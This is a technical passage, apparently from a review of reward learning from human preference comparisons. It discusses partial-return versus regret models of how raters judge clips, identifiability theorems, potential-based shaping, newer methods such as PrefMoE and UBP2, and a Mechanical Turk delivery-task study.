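To see which parts of the system mattered, the researchers reran it without some of them. They used computed labels, 700 for each robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game, so these tests show how well the fitting works when the answers contain no mistakes. They did not test the system without the 10% allowance for random answers, and the allowance's main benefit could not have appeared with error-free labels.

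Choosing queries by disagreement gave mixed results, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing them at random. The researchers called their rule a crude approximation. They would have preferred to pick queries by the expected value of the information in the answer, which is closer to what Akrour's group had done in 2012.

Collecting all the labels at the start did badly and produced the endless rallies in Pong, probably because the reward model learned little about winning points. An untrained Pong player loses nearly every point, so clips of its play mostly show the difference between losing a point and not losing one, with few examples of winning. The agent then became good at avoiding losses and reached long rallies that no labelled clip had covered. If labels had arrived throughout training, a rater would have seen some of those rallies and could have preferred clips in which the agent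 scored.

Regression on the true totals did much worse than comparisons on the robot tasks, although a total contains more information than a comparison. Training minimised the squared difference between each segment's true total reward and the model's total, so a few segments with large rewards can dominate the fit. A 10% error adds 100 to the loss when the total is 100, but only 0.01 when the total is 1. The gradient of a comparison's loss with respect to a segment's predicted total is never larger than 1 in size. On Atari, where neither method was consistently better, the researchers had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, which removes this problem.

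Regression does not solve the credit problem either. The squared error depends on the predicted rewards of a segment's steps only through their sum, so training pushes each of them by the same amount. This would happen even if people could give exact scores.

### Newer methods that keep the sum

Recent work has improved results considerably by changing the reward network or the choice of segments to compare, while keeping the sum of rewards and the logistic function.

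*PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses disagreement between raters. A single reward model has to average conflicting standards, for example when some people value a steady gait and others value speed. *PrefMoE* uses four sub-networks, called experts, that each output a reward for every step. Another small network takes the whole clip as input and outputs a weight for each expert. The weighted rewards then add up over the clip as usual.

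The method scored an average of 84.3 on simulated walking and running tasks with labels from 100 crowdworkers, on a scale where a random policy scores about 0 and an expert policy about 100. A version of the model with one expert instead of several scored 77.4, and a standard network that sees one step at a time scored 60.7. Most of the gain over the standard network therefore came from the design both versions share, in which the reward for a step can depend on earlier steps in the clip. Using several experts added the remaining 6.9 points.

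Using several experts helped less on Meta-World, where the average success rate was 74.6% with four experts and 73.4% with one. The standard network did best on the window-closing task. Yuan and colleagues think that people judge that task in much the same way, which would leave no differences in judgment for the experts to separate.

*UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) changes how the agent explores and which pairs the system chooses for comparison. The agent learns to predict the consequences of its actions and plans ahead, with a bonus for plans whose outcome or reward is uncertain. The system chooses pairs that combine high predicted reward with high uncertainty, whereas the 2017 rule used only disagreement. Over ten Meta-World tasks, the average success rate during training was 76.1%, against 62.6% for the same system without the bonuses and the new query rule, and about 61%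 for two earlier methods. Removing only the query rule lowered the average to 69.3%.

This suggests that the choice of questions can matter a good deal, even though choosing them by disagreement alone gave mixed results in 2017. However, Nabail and colleagues computed every label from the task's true reward, so their result does not show how much better questions would help with human raters.

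## What comparisons of sums reveal about the reward function

A few hundred labels usually fit many reward functions, and better questions narrow the range faster. But even unlimited labels may fit several functions, and these may imply different optimal behavior for the agent. One way to find out whether this happens is to suppose that people answer exactly as the partial-return model predicts, and ask what a learner could infer from their answers.

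### What it takes to be identifiable

Knox and colleagues turned this question into a definition. Choose a task, with its true reward function, and a segment length n. List every possible pair of n-step segments and put each pair to the preference model infinitely many times, drawing each answer with the probability that the model gives it. Then find the reward functions that fit these answers best, meaning those with the lowest cross-entropy loss under the same model. The model is identifiable if every best-fitting function has exactly the same optimal policies as the true one, whatever the task and whatever n. (The learner also has to infer the discount factor, which one-step segments cannot reveal.)

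With unlimited answers, a best-fitting function reproduces the probability of every answer. So a model fails the test if, in some task, two reward functions can produce the same probabilities but have different optimal policies. The learner doesn't have to recover the true rewards, so a function with every reward doubled would do just as well.

Knox and colleagues call this a normative analysis. They ask how we would want people to answer, given what a learner can infer from the answers. A model could pass this test without describing how anyone actually answers.

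### Order and size

The log-odds that an answer favors the better segment equal the gap between the two sums, so the rate of mistakes determines the gap. If 12% of the answers favor the worse segment, the gap is about 2, and if 5% do, it is about 3. Noiseless labels contain no mistakes, whether the gap is 0.1 or 100, so they reveal only how the segments rank.

Noiseless labels give the same ranking for three clips with sums 0, 1 and 3 as for three with sums 0, 1 and 100. With logistic errors, people would pick the middle clip over the top one 12% of the time in the first case and almost never in the second. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) describes each comparison by the set of reward functions consistent with it. A comparison with a known error rate is consistent only with reward functions that satisfy an equation between the two returns, while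 a noiseless comparison is consistent with all those that satisfy an inequality.

A learner gets more information from people who make mistakes than from people who don't, but only because the mistakes follow a known curve. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, warn that many other kinds of error would not provide this extra information. For example, if raters erred 10% of the time regardless of the gap between the two sums, the labels would again reveal only the order of the sums.

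### Two tasks that one-step labels cannot tell apart

In Theorem 3.2, Knox and colleagues prove that in some tasks, the partial-return model with noiseless labels and evenly split ties is not identifiable. They give two proofs, one using an action with a chance outcome and the other involving no chance.

In the version without chance, an agent at a junction can end the episode at once for a reward of −10, or take a detour by stepping to a side state and from there to the end. From the side state it can also step back to the junction. Every step except the immediate ending has the same reward. In one task this reward is −4, so the detour totals −8 and is the better choice. In another it is −6, so the detour totals −12 and the agent should end the episode at once.

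If a rater compares one-step segments, the answers are the same in both tasks. Ordinary steps tie with one another, and each beats the immediate ending, since −4 and −6 are both better than −10. A learner with data from the first task could therefore fit every label with the rewards of the second. An agent trained on those rewards would make the wrong choice at the junction in the first task.

If people's errors were logistic, their answers would distinguish the tasks. The reward gap between an ordinary step and the immediate ending is 6 in the first task and 4 in the second, so people would prefer the ending about once in 400 answers in the first and once in 56 in the second. These gaps still do not determine the choice at the junction, because adding a constant to every reward leaves them unchanged. The difference between the tasks is also hard to measure in practice. If a tenth of all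 answers are random, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, a thousand answers to this question would contain about 52 votes for the ending in the first task and 66 in the second, with chance variation of 7 or 8 either way.

Small gaps are much easier to measure than large ones. The information that one answer provides about the gap is proportional to P(1 − P), which is about 0.2 for a gap of 1 and 0.0025 for a gap of 6. A learner would therefore do better to measure a large gap as a chain of small ones, if the task contains steps with rewards in between.

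Two-step segments would distinguish these two tasks even without errors. A clip of the full detour sums to −8 or −12, while a clip in which the agent ends the episode and then stays in the final state, where rewards are 0, sums to −10. Knox and colleagues therefore make the detour n + 1 steps long for segments of n steps. If ending at once has negative reward f and each step of the detour has reward c + f/(n + 1), the detour totals f + (n + 1)c. It is then better than ending at once when c is positive and worse when c is negative. With f = −10 and n = 1, the two tasks above have c = 1 and c = −1.

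The labels must not change when c turns negative, which means that n ordinary steps must still beat the immediate ending:

$$n\left(c + \frac{f}{n+1}\right) > f \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad nc > \frac{f}{n+1}$$

The paper prints a different condition, nc < f, which appears to be an error. With f = −10 and n = 1, it would require c to be below −10, so the reward for an ordinary step would be below −15. One-step labels would then favour the immediate ending, and the learner could detect the change from them. Under the corrected condition, c has to stay above −5, so the reward for an ordinary step stays above −10 and the labels stay the same. The theorem is unaffected, because the worked examples satisfy the corrected condition.

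The misleading tasks are those in which the penalty for an ordinary step is more than 10/(n + 1) and less than 10/n. That range is 5 to 10 for one-step segments and 0.385 to 0.4 for 25-step segments. The second range is narrow enough to make the example look contrived, but only because the detour is just one step longer than the segments. If the detour takes 50 steps, any penalty between 0.2 and 0.4 leaves the labels on 25-step segments unchanged and makes the detour the wrong choice. The danger is greatest when a decision plays out over many more steps than a clip contains, which must be common with clips of one or two seconds.

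### Patterns that cancel inside every clip

Some changes to the reward function cannot be detected from comparisons, even when the answers contain errors. Suppose that all the clips are two-step segments of one fixed path, and that we add +1 to the first reward, −1 to the second, +1 to the third, and so on. In the corridor, the rewards on the way from cell 4 to the goal change from −1, −1, −1, −1 to 0, −2, 0, −2. Any two neighbouring rewards still sum to −2, so the model's predicted probability for each answer stays the same. For three-step segments, the pattern +1, +1, −2 cancels in the same way. In general, any pattern that repeats every n steps and sums to zero over one repeat cancels inside every n-step segment.

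Varied paths remove the ambiguity because their segments contain different mixes of steps. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* writes a return as the number of times each kind of step occurs multiplied by that step's reward, summed over all kinds of step. Comparisons can't detect a change in the rewards if it adds the same amount to the return of every segment in the data. This happens on the fixed path because every two-step segment contains one step whose reward was raised and one whose reward was lowered. Comparing these segments with one that has a different mix would reveal the change.

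The corridor supplies one. If we add 1 to the reward for every step from an even-numbered cell and subtract 1 for every step from an odd-numbered cell, the changes cancel in every clip that contains only ordinary moves, including those in which the agent turns back, because ordinary moves alternate between even and odd cells. But a step left from cell 4 runs into the wall and leaves the agent where it is. If a clip consists of two such steps, its sum rises from −2 to 0. People would choose this clip over an ordinary one half the time under the true rewards and 88% of the time under the altered rewards.

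With the altered rewards, pushing against the wall gives a reward of 0, while walking from cell 4 to the goal still gives a total of −4. The best policy is therefore to push against the wall forever. If no rater sees a wall-pushing clip, the labels cannot rule out this reward function. This problem does not arise under the definition of identifiability, which assumes that every possible segment appears in the data, but real data contain only clips that some agent has produced.

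### What fragments and whole trajectories leave open

Skalse and colleagues took a more general approach. For each kind of data, they worked out which changes to the reward function cannot be detected with any amount of that data, and compared these with the changes that an application can tolerate. For computing an optimal policy, the data are good enough when every undetectable change leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

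Their tasks have finitely many states and actions and a known discount factor below 1, and rewards may depend on the state that a step leads to. They analysed two kinds of comparison. A fragment is a segment of any length that can start anywhere, including a segment with no steps at all. A whole trajectory begins in one of the task's start states and continues forever, so an episode that ends carries on with rewards of 0. In both cases the score is the discounted sum of rewards. These are the changes that unlimited comparisons cannot detect:

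| What people compare | With logistic errors | Without errors |
|---|---|---|
| Fragments | Changes to the rewards of steps that cannot happen | The same, plus multiplying all rewards by a positive number; in some tasks, any change that preserves the order of the single-step rewards and leaves zero at zero |
| Whole trajectories | Changes to the rewards of steps that the agent can never reach, and potential-based shaping with the same potential at every start state | The same, plus multiplying all rewards by a positive number; in some tasks, further changes |

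The entry for fragments with errors is remarkably strong, since it means that the answers determine the reward of every step that can happen. The proof takes a few lines. Compare a single step with the empty fragment, whose sum is 0. The log-odds of preferring the step equal its reward, multiplied by a number β that describes how sharply people respond to gaps. If β is 1 and people prefer a step to nothing 73% of the time, the reward is 1. (If β is unknown, only the scale of the rewards remains open.)

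The proof requires comparing a clip with no clip, which nobody can ask a rater to do. When segments have equal length, this comparison is unavailable, and comparisons again cannot detect a constant offset. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the result relies on "very flexible comparisons" and leave limits on length for future work. Their result is therefore compatible with the failures that Knox and colleagues found, which all involve segments of one fixed length.

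Comparisons of whole trajectories cannot detect potential-based shaping if every start state has the same potential. Shaping adds to each step's reward the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the current one. Over an infinite trajectory, the added terms cancel except for the potential of the start state, which is subtracted from the return. All returns therefore shift by the same amount, and no comparison changes. Shaping never changes the optimal policies, so this ambiguity does no harm when the goal is to find one.

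If comparisons of fragments contain no errors, how much they reveal about the reward function depends on the task. For example, a task might have one state, two actions with rewards of 1 and 1.9, and a discount factor of 0.9. Taking the better action once is then worth as much as taking the other action twice, since 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. This tie determines the ratio between the rewards, leaving only their scale unknown. At the other extreme, a task may have a single positive reward followed by zeros forever, and any positive value for that reward gives the same order of fragments.

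That last task offers the agent no choices, so the ambiguity has no effect on the optimal policy. In other tasks it can change that policy, and Skalse and colleagues identify noiseless comparisons of fragments as the main exception to their otherwise reassuring findings. They trace the problem to tasks with chance outcomes, in which an agent has to weigh the sizes of gains and losses. In the junction example, by contrast, if raters could compare fragments of unequal length, they could compare the whole detour with the immediate ending, and noiseless labels would show which was better.

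Skalse and colleagues proved that noiseless comparisons of whole trajectories cannot detect the changes in the table, and noted that in some tasks other changes also go undetected. Later work suggests that these other cases arise because people don't get to compare every trajectory. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) showed that if two reward functions that depend only on the current step rank all trajectories the same way, their returns are equal up to a positive factor and a constant. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that such changes in the returns correspond exactly to positive scaling and potential-based shaping of the rewards, both of which are harmless. So an order of all trajectories can be enough to determine the rewards up to harmless changes, because the return of a long trajectory combines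 so many rewards that the order leaves little room to change them. But "all trajectories" includes every sequence of states and actions one could write down, even one in which the corridor agent jumps from cell 4 to cell 1. A rater who sees only behaviour that the task allows does not supply the full order.

### Why regret needs no errors

Knox and colleagues state in Theorem 3.1 that the regret model is identifiable whenever people favour the segment with lower regret more than half the time and choose each segment equally often when the regrets are equal. This includes both noiseless answers and answers with logistic errors.

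The proof uses the fact that a segment has zero regret if every action in it is optimal, and positive regret otherwise. The highest-ranked segments are therefore exactly the optimal ones, and since the data contain every possible segment, the learner can identify the optimal actions from them. So two reward functions that produce the same ranking have the same optimal policies, whatever the sizes of the differences in regret between segments.

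Sums have no such minimum, so the segment with the highest sum isn't necessarily optimal. In both junction tasks, ordinary steps have a higher sum than ending immediately, although taking the detour is right in only one. Regret is lower for the right choice in both tasks. When ordinary steps have a reward of −4, stepping towards the detour has a regret of 0 and ending immediately has a regret of 2. When they have a reward of −6, the two regrets are swapped.

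Another score shares this advantage with regret: a segment's summed reward plus the value of its last state. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* shows that if people compare segments by this score, their noiseless preferences determine the rewards up to a positive factor and a constant. Part of the proof compares one-step segments that end in the same state, so the end values cancel and only the rewards differ.

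The regret theorem assumes a rater who can already solve the task. To mark the immediate ending as a mistake in the first junction task, a rater must have worked out that the detour has the higher return. The answers reveal the optimal actions because the rater knew them, which moves the planning from the learner to the person. Knox and colleagues say that the assumption will hold less well where people have little expertise, and compare it to the assumption in imitation learning that demonstrations are close to optimal. The learner must also solve the task for each candidate reward function, because it needs the optimal values under that function to check it against the answers. The theorem assumes exact values, but the experiments used approximate ones.

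The theorem covers only optimal policies. Skalse and Abate argue that a reward function should rank all policies correctly, since in complex tasks an algorithm seldom finds the best one. Noiseless regret labels on single steps would not ensure this. A mistake with a regret of 1 would be labeled better than one with a regret of 3, but the label would be the same if the larger regret were 1.5. Making the small mistake twice is better than making the large one once if the larger regret is 3, but worse if it is 1.5.

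Regret-based comparisons have another limit when the task changes after training. Skalse and colleagues show that an action's advantage, which is its regret with the sign reversed, stays the same if reward is moved between the action's possible outcomes without changing the average. Suppose a robot's throw lands in a box half the time, earning 2, and otherwise earns 0, and the episode ends either way. Regret-based answers would be the same if a hit earned 0 and a miss earned 2, because the average is 1 in both cases. If the robot later gets a better arm and hits the box 90% of the time, a throw is worth 1.8 under the true rewards and 0.2 under the swapped ones. Comparisons of summed rewards with logistic errors would have distinguished the two reward functions, since a clip of a hit would have a sum 2 higher than a clip of a miss under the true rewards and 2 lower under the swapped ones.

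Regret may also explain why the standard fitting procedure works as often as it does. A segment's regret is a sum over its steps, so a person who judges by regret answers like someone adding up rewards, with each step's advantage as its reward. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) cites a 2024 proof that fitting the partial-return model to such answers yields a reward function equivalent to the advantages of an optimal policy. It suggests that this is why the standard model learned good reward functions from people trained to judge by regret. In the corridor, the fitted rewards would be 0 for a step right, −2 for a step left and −1 for pushing against the wall. As long as fitting does not shift them all by a constant, an agent that maximises their sum walks straight to the goal, even though the raters judged by regret rather than partial return.

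## Why leaving out start and end states matters

The partial-return model predicts a tie between walking the corridor from cell 4 to cell 2 and walking back, because it leaves out the states where the clips start and end.

Knox and colleagues build those states into their definition of regret. In a task without chance outcomes, the regret of a segment A is

$$\text{regret}(A) = V(s_0) - \big(R(A) + V(s_n)\big)$$

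where $s_0$ is the segment's first state, $s_n$ is its last state, and V is the state value. V(s₀) is the most the agent could have collected from the start of the clip onward. R(A) + V(sₙ) is the most it can still end up with once the clip is over, including the rewards it collected on the way. The difference is what the agent's actions cost it.

The walk towards the goal has a regret of −4 − (−2 − 2) = 0, and the walk away from it has a regret of −2 − (−2 − 4) = 4. The regret model applies the logistic function to the difference of 4 and predicts that people choose the walk towards the goal with probability $1/(1 + e^{-4})$, or about 0.98.

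Ties like the one in the corridor are common. Knox and colleagues point out that chess, go and soccer have the same reward at every step until the game ends. So under the partial-return model, a clip in which a chess player blunders away the queen is just as good as one in which the player wins the opponent's queen.

Their other example produces a wrong prediction rather than a tie. One clip ends just before a speeding car hits a brick wall. In the other, a car already heading for the wall swerves and escapes with a scrape. Suppose that a crash has a reward of −100 and a scrape −5, that the first car can no longer avoid crashing when its clip ends, and that the second car could not have done better than a scrape. The first clip then has a partial return of 0 and a regret of 100, and the second has a partial return of −5 and a regret of 0. The partial-return model predicts that more than 99%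 of answers favour the car that is about to crash.

### Extra rewards that leave the best behaviour unchanged

Partial returns also depend on extra rewards that don't affect the optimal policy. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell asked which rewards a designer can add to a task, for example to speed up learning, without changing what the agent should do.

The obvious kind of bonus, a reward for each step towards the goal, can change which behaviour is optimal. Suppose the corridor agent gets an extra 3 for each such step, so a step right has a reward of 2 and a step left still has −1. The agent can now gain 1 every two steps by pacing back and forth between cells 2 and 3. It can do this forever, so reaching the goal is no longer optimal.

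Potential-based shaping prevents this by charging the agent for going back. If Φ(s) is the potential that the designer assigns to state s, the new reward for a step from s to the next state s′ is

$$r'(s, a, s') = r(s, a, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

To see why the optimal policies stay the same, add up the extra terms over an episode that visits the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, discounting them as the agent does:

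$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big) + \gamma^2\big(\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)\big) + \dots = -\Phi(s_0)$$

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does every later term. Only Φ(s₀) has nothing to cancel it. (If the episode ends, its final state must have a potential of 0. If it goes on forever, discounting shrinks the last term to nothing.)

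The return from s₀ therefore falls by Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. The terms cancel in every episode, so they also cancel on average when outcomes are random.

### The same optimal policy, three different predictions

A clip usually stops partway through an episode, and then the cancellation leaves two terms instead of one. With no discounting, the extra rewards over a clip of n steps add up to

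$$\big(\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \big(\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big) + \dots + \big(\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_{n-1})\big) = \Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Potential-based shaping changes a clip's partial return by the potential of its end state minus the potential of its start state. If this amount differs between two clips, the partial-return model predicts different answers before and after shaping, although shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

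The table shows how large the effect can be in the corridor. The last column is the predicted probability that people choose the walk towards the goal.

| Potential of a cell | Reward for a step right | Reward for a step left | Sum, cell 4 to cell 2 | Sum, cell 2 to cell 4 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 everywhere (no shaping) | −1 | −1 | −2 | −2 | 0.5 |
| Minus the distance to the goal | 0 | −2 | 0 | −4 | 0.98 |
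| Twice the distance to the goal | −3 | 1 | −6 | 2 | 0.0003 |

Always stepping right is optimal in all three rows. In the last row, the agent gains 1 for a step left but loses 3 when it comes back, so the detour lowers its return by 2, as it does without shaping. But the partial-return model predicts that almost nobody prefers the walk towards the goal.

A designer who only wants the right behaviour has no reason to prefer one of these reward functions to another. To use the partial-return model, though, the designer has to assume that raters add up one of them in particular. The regret model does not require this choice. Shaping lowers the value of every state by its potential, so the regret of a clip becomes

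$$V(s_0) - \Phi(s_0) - \big(R(A) + \Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0) + V(s_n) - \Phi(s_n)\big) = V(s_0) - \big(R(A) + V(s_n)\big)$$

which is the regret it had before.

### When the difference disappears

Shaping has no effect on the predicted answer if it changes both sums equally. This happens when the clips share a start state and both reach the end of the episode, where the potential is 0, because shaping then subtracts the start state's potential from both sums. In tasks without chance outcomes, the partial-return and regret models make identical predictions for such pairs. Examples are two whole runs from the same start state, or two chatbot answers to the same prompt if the conversation ends there.

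Even these pairs are not safe if the agent discounts later rewards and the model of the rater does not, as in the Atari experiments of Christiano and colleagues. Shaping that preserves the optimal policies of a discounting agent has to include γ, but the clip's sum adds up the terms at full weight. The extra rewards then come to

$$\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0) - (1-\gamma)\big(\Phi(s_1) + \Phi(s_2) + \dots + \Phi(s_n)\big)$$

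The last part depends on every state the clip passes through. Suppose that two 25-step clips start in the same state, end the episode on their last step and have equal partial returns before shaping. In between, the first passes through 24 states with a potential of 10 and the second through 24 states with a potential of 0. With γ = 0.99, shaping lowers the first clip's sum by 0.01 × 240 = 2.4 relative to the second's. The predicted probability that people choose the second clip rises from 0.5 to 0.92.

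Discounting the clip's sum by the same γ removes the last part, but it assumes that raters discount the same way. Knox and colleagues suspect that learning would work best with whatever discounting the rater used. They are sceptical about fixing a factor below 1 in advance because, they say, psychologists and economists have firmly established that people do not typically discount by a constant factor per step. They call this guidance speculative.

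### State value as the potential

The second row of the table uses minus the distance to the goal as the potential, which in the corridor is the state value. Using the state value as the potential in any undiscounted task without chance outcomes changes a clip's partial return to

$$R(A) + V(s_n) - V(s_0) = -\text{regret}(A)$$

In such tasks, the advantages from the previous section are therefore the original rewards after shaping with the state value as the potential. Ng, Harada and Russell singled out this potential as especially helpful to a learning agent because it makes the value of every state 0, so the agent only has to learn the differences between actions.

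*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* calls the left-hand side the clip's change in expected return. It treats this as a separate model of how people judge clips, because the equality with regret does not hold when outcomes depend on chance.

A system that assumes people compare sums of reward can fit answers based on regret if its reward network is flexible enough to learn these shaped rewards, but the learned reward then mixes what the person wants with the layout of the task. Suppose the corridor's goal moves from the right end to the left end. The original reward of −1 per step still makes the shortest route to the goal optimal. Under the shaped rewards of 0 for a step right and −2 for a step left, the best policy never reaches the goal, because these rewards still contain the values that the cells had when the goal was on the right.

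### What people chose in the delivery task

Knox and colleagues tested their model on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The participants judged clips of a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. The van gets a reward of +50 for reaching the destination and −50 for hitting a sheep, and either one ends the episode. Each move gives −1 on ordinary road and −2 on brick. Some cells also contain a coin worth +1 or a roadblock worth −1. The researchers designed the game so that bad driving would be easy to spot but the best route would be hard to work out from most cells.

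The instructions gave all rewards in dollars and stated that the goal was to make the most money for the delivery business. The subjects drove the van on several practice maps and then on the real one. Each then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-step clips.

The researchers recruited 143 people. They discarded the answers of 58 who did badly on a test of the rules, and of another 35 who at least once preferred a clip with a sheep collision to a clip without one. The remaining 50 supplied 1,812 preferences, so the results describe people who understood the task well and paid attention.

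To test whether start and end states influence people's answers, the researchers looked at pairs of clips with the same gap in partial return and checked whether people favoured the clip that improved the van's position more. They measured improvement as the state value at the end of a clip minus the state value at its start. Two gaps, −1 and −2, had enough varied data for the test. For both, the rank correlation between improvement and people's choices was at least 0.3 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one), which was very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001). The partial-return model predicts no correlation here, so this is the most direct evidence in the study that people take account of more than the rewards inside a clip.

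The regret model predicted the answers better than the partial-return model. The researchers used the game's true rewards to compute each clip's partial return and regret, and fitted only a scaling factor for each model. On held-out answers, the average cross-entropy loss was 0.57 for the regret model and 0.62 for the partial-return model, compared with 0.69 for guessing 50% every time.

A loss of 0.62 corresponds to a typical probability of 0.54 for the answer the person gave, and a loss of 0.57 to about 0.56. The regret model is better, but both models leave most of the variation in people's answers unexplained. Adding a constant rate of random answers, following Christiano and colleagues, did not improve either model.

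The researchers also chose many of the pairs because the two models disagreed about them. This makes the comparison more sensitive, but the gap in loss would probably be smaller on random clips.

A third model gave separate weights to the start state's value, the partial return and the end state's value, and it had the lowest loss, 0.55. With the partial return's weight scaled to 1, the fitted weights were 0.94 for the end value and −0.53 for the start value. In the regret model these weights are 1 and −1, and in the partial-return model both are 0. People therefore gave the end state almost the full weight it has in the regret model, but gave the start state only about half.

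The fitted weights also give a more realistic prediction for the corridor. Before rescaling, they were −0.18 for the start value, 0.34 for the partial return and 0.32 for the end value. If people judged the corridor as these subjects judged the van, they would choose the walk towards the goal about 73% of the time. The partial-return model predicts 50%, and the regret model with unscaled rewards predicts 98%.

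### How well agents learned from the answers

Predicting preferences matters mainly because it should lead to better behaviour. Knox and colleagues therefore split the 1,812 preferences at random into training sets of different sizes, learned a reward function from each set under each model, and computed the best policy for each learned reward function. They scored each policy by the true rewards, on a scale where random driving scores 0 and an optimal policy scores 1, and counted scores above 0.9 as near-optimal.

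With training sets of about 180 preferences or more, both models produced near-optimal policies every time. The regret model had the higher average return in all but three of these comparisons, though the differences were small. With sets of about 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model reached near-optimal performance more often. Its advantage was statistically significant at every size tested except the smallest, 18.

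The researchers then used the learned rewards on 100 new maps with the same reward rules but different layouts. The two models did about equally well at some training-set sizes, and the regret model did better at the others. With about 90 or 360 preferences, the partial-return model failed to reach near-optimal performance roughly twice as often as the regret model.

The choice of model affected how many answers the system needed more than it affected the final result. However, the partial-return model succeeded partly because of clips the researchers added to help it. When they trained it on only the first 1,437 preferences, it did worse than random driving. They collected the rest using pairs in which one clip ended the episode earlier than the other.

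The design may also have put the partial-return model at a disadvantage. The learned reward was a weighted sum of only six features, presumably the game's reward components such as coins, brick and sheep, so it could not include a bonus for getting closer to the destination. A neural network that takes the van's position as input could learn such a bonus, so a system like that of Christiano and colleagues might have fitted these answers better than the results suggest.

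### Starting both clips in the same state

One fix is to compare only clips that start in the same state, as Wilson and colleagues did. The start value is then the same for both clips and cancels out. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* includes this requirement in its definition of a preference dataset.

Giving both clips the same start state doesn't solve the problem of different end states. Suppose two corridor clips both start in cell 2. In one, the agent steps right twice and reaches the goal. In the other, it steps left twice and ends in cell 4. The partial returns are both −2, and the regrets are 0 and 4, as in the walks that started in different cells. Judging by the delivery task, the start state affects people's answers less than the end state does, so a shared start state removes only the smaller effect.

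It also requires resetting the agent to a chosen state, which *SP3O* notes is impossible in some environments.

### Adding the value of the end state

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, by Henrik Marklund and Benjamin Van Roy, defines the bootstrapped return as the partial return plus an estimate of the return after the clip. In the corridor, with correct estimates, the bootstrapped return is −2 − 2 = −4 for the walk towards the goal and −2 − 4 = −6 for the walk away from it. The predicted probability of choosing the walk towards the goal is 0.88.

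The bootstrapped return ignores where a clip starts. For example, the walk from cell 4 to cell 2 and a clip in which the agent goes from cell 2 to cell 1 and back both have a partial return of −2 and end in cell 2, so their bootstrapped returns are equal. The walk has a regret of 0 because the agent makes two steps of progress, while the other clip has a regret of 2 because the agent makes none. With the weights from the delivery task, people would choose the walk about 59% of the time, which is closer to the 50% that equal bootstrapped returns predict than to the 88% that the regret model predicts.

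Knox and colleagues also tried a model based on the partial return plus the end state's optimal value. When they trained on the human answers, the regret model did at least as well as this one at every training-set size. This is some evidence that the start state is worth including, even if people give it only half the weight that the regret model does.

The bootstrapped return also allows for errors in the rater's estimate of future return. Suppose a rater prefers the walk to cell 4 because they wrongly believe that cell 4 contains a lift straight to the goal. A learner that uses the regret model computes state values from how the corridor really works, so it can explain the preference only by inferring that the rater finds cell 4 rewarding in itself. A learner that uses the bootstrapped return can instead attribute the preference to a mistaken belief about what happens next. Clips that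 end in the same state help it separate the rater's rewards from their beliefs, because the end values cancel.

### Do raters know how to play well?

*SP3O* objects to the regret model on the ground that people may not know the optimal policy, and proposes that they judge by how well the policy they are watching would continue. For a clip of L steps, its score is

$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{L-2} r_{L-1} + \gamma^{L-1}\hat{Q}$$

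Here $\hat{Q}$ is the rater's estimate of the discounted return from the clip's last action onward, if the agent keeps following its current policy. The estimate may be wrong by up to a fixed amount. The rater needs to understand only how this agent behaves, and the clips provide some evidence about that.

The rater's estimate counts less in longer clips. With γ = 0.99, an error in it has a weight of 0.96 in a 5-step clip and 0.61 in a 50-step clip. But longer clips also mean fewer comparisons for the same amount of viewing. *SP3O* tested this trade-off on a simulated running robot and found that the best clip length increased with the number of steps available for viewing.

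The model can behave almost like the partial-return model when the agent is bad. If an untrained corridor agent hardly ever reaches the goal from any cell, its expected future return is about equally low everywhere. The end values then nearly cancel, and the walks towards and away from the goal nearly tie again. A rater who wants the agent to get closer to the goal would still prefer the walk towards it.

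The *SP3O* experiments used no human raters. On the robot tasks, a program computed the preferences from the true rewards and estimated the agent's future return as the rewards it collected after the clip. At the longest episode length, the method beat three other algorithms on all three robot tasks with at least one of three clip lengths. This shows that the method can work if raters can foresee what the agent will do, but it doesn't show that people judge clips this way.

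The delivery task partly answers the objection. Its subjects could not easily work out the best route, yet the regret model still predicted their answers better than the partial-return model did, so the regret model does not require people to know optimal play exactly. However, the destination was visible on a small map, and the subjects had practised the game. Judging how far a simulated robot with a dozen joints falls short of its best possible movement is much harder.

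The regret model also takes more computation to fit, because it needs the state values under each candidate reward function. Knox and colleagues avoided solving the task again at each update by preparing a collection of policies in advance (70 for the delivery task). For each policy, they calculated the expected total of each reward feature from each state. They could then estimate the state values for any candidate reward function by applying its weights to these totals and taking the best policy in the collection. This works when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, but choosing a good collection of policies may be difficult in complex tasks. The regret model's training loss also fluctuated, so they kept the reward function with the lowest loss.

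Another response is to make people's answers fit the model. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* tried showing people the regret or partial return of each clip, training them to follow one of the models, and rewording the question. Showing the numbers and training both brought answers close to the chosen model. But the numbers come from the true reward function, which nobody has in real applications. Training may also transfer badly. In a new task, people trained on one of the two models did not follow it at all, perhaps because the experiment had tired them. Rewording the question helped only for some models in some settings.

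### Assuming sums when people judge by regret

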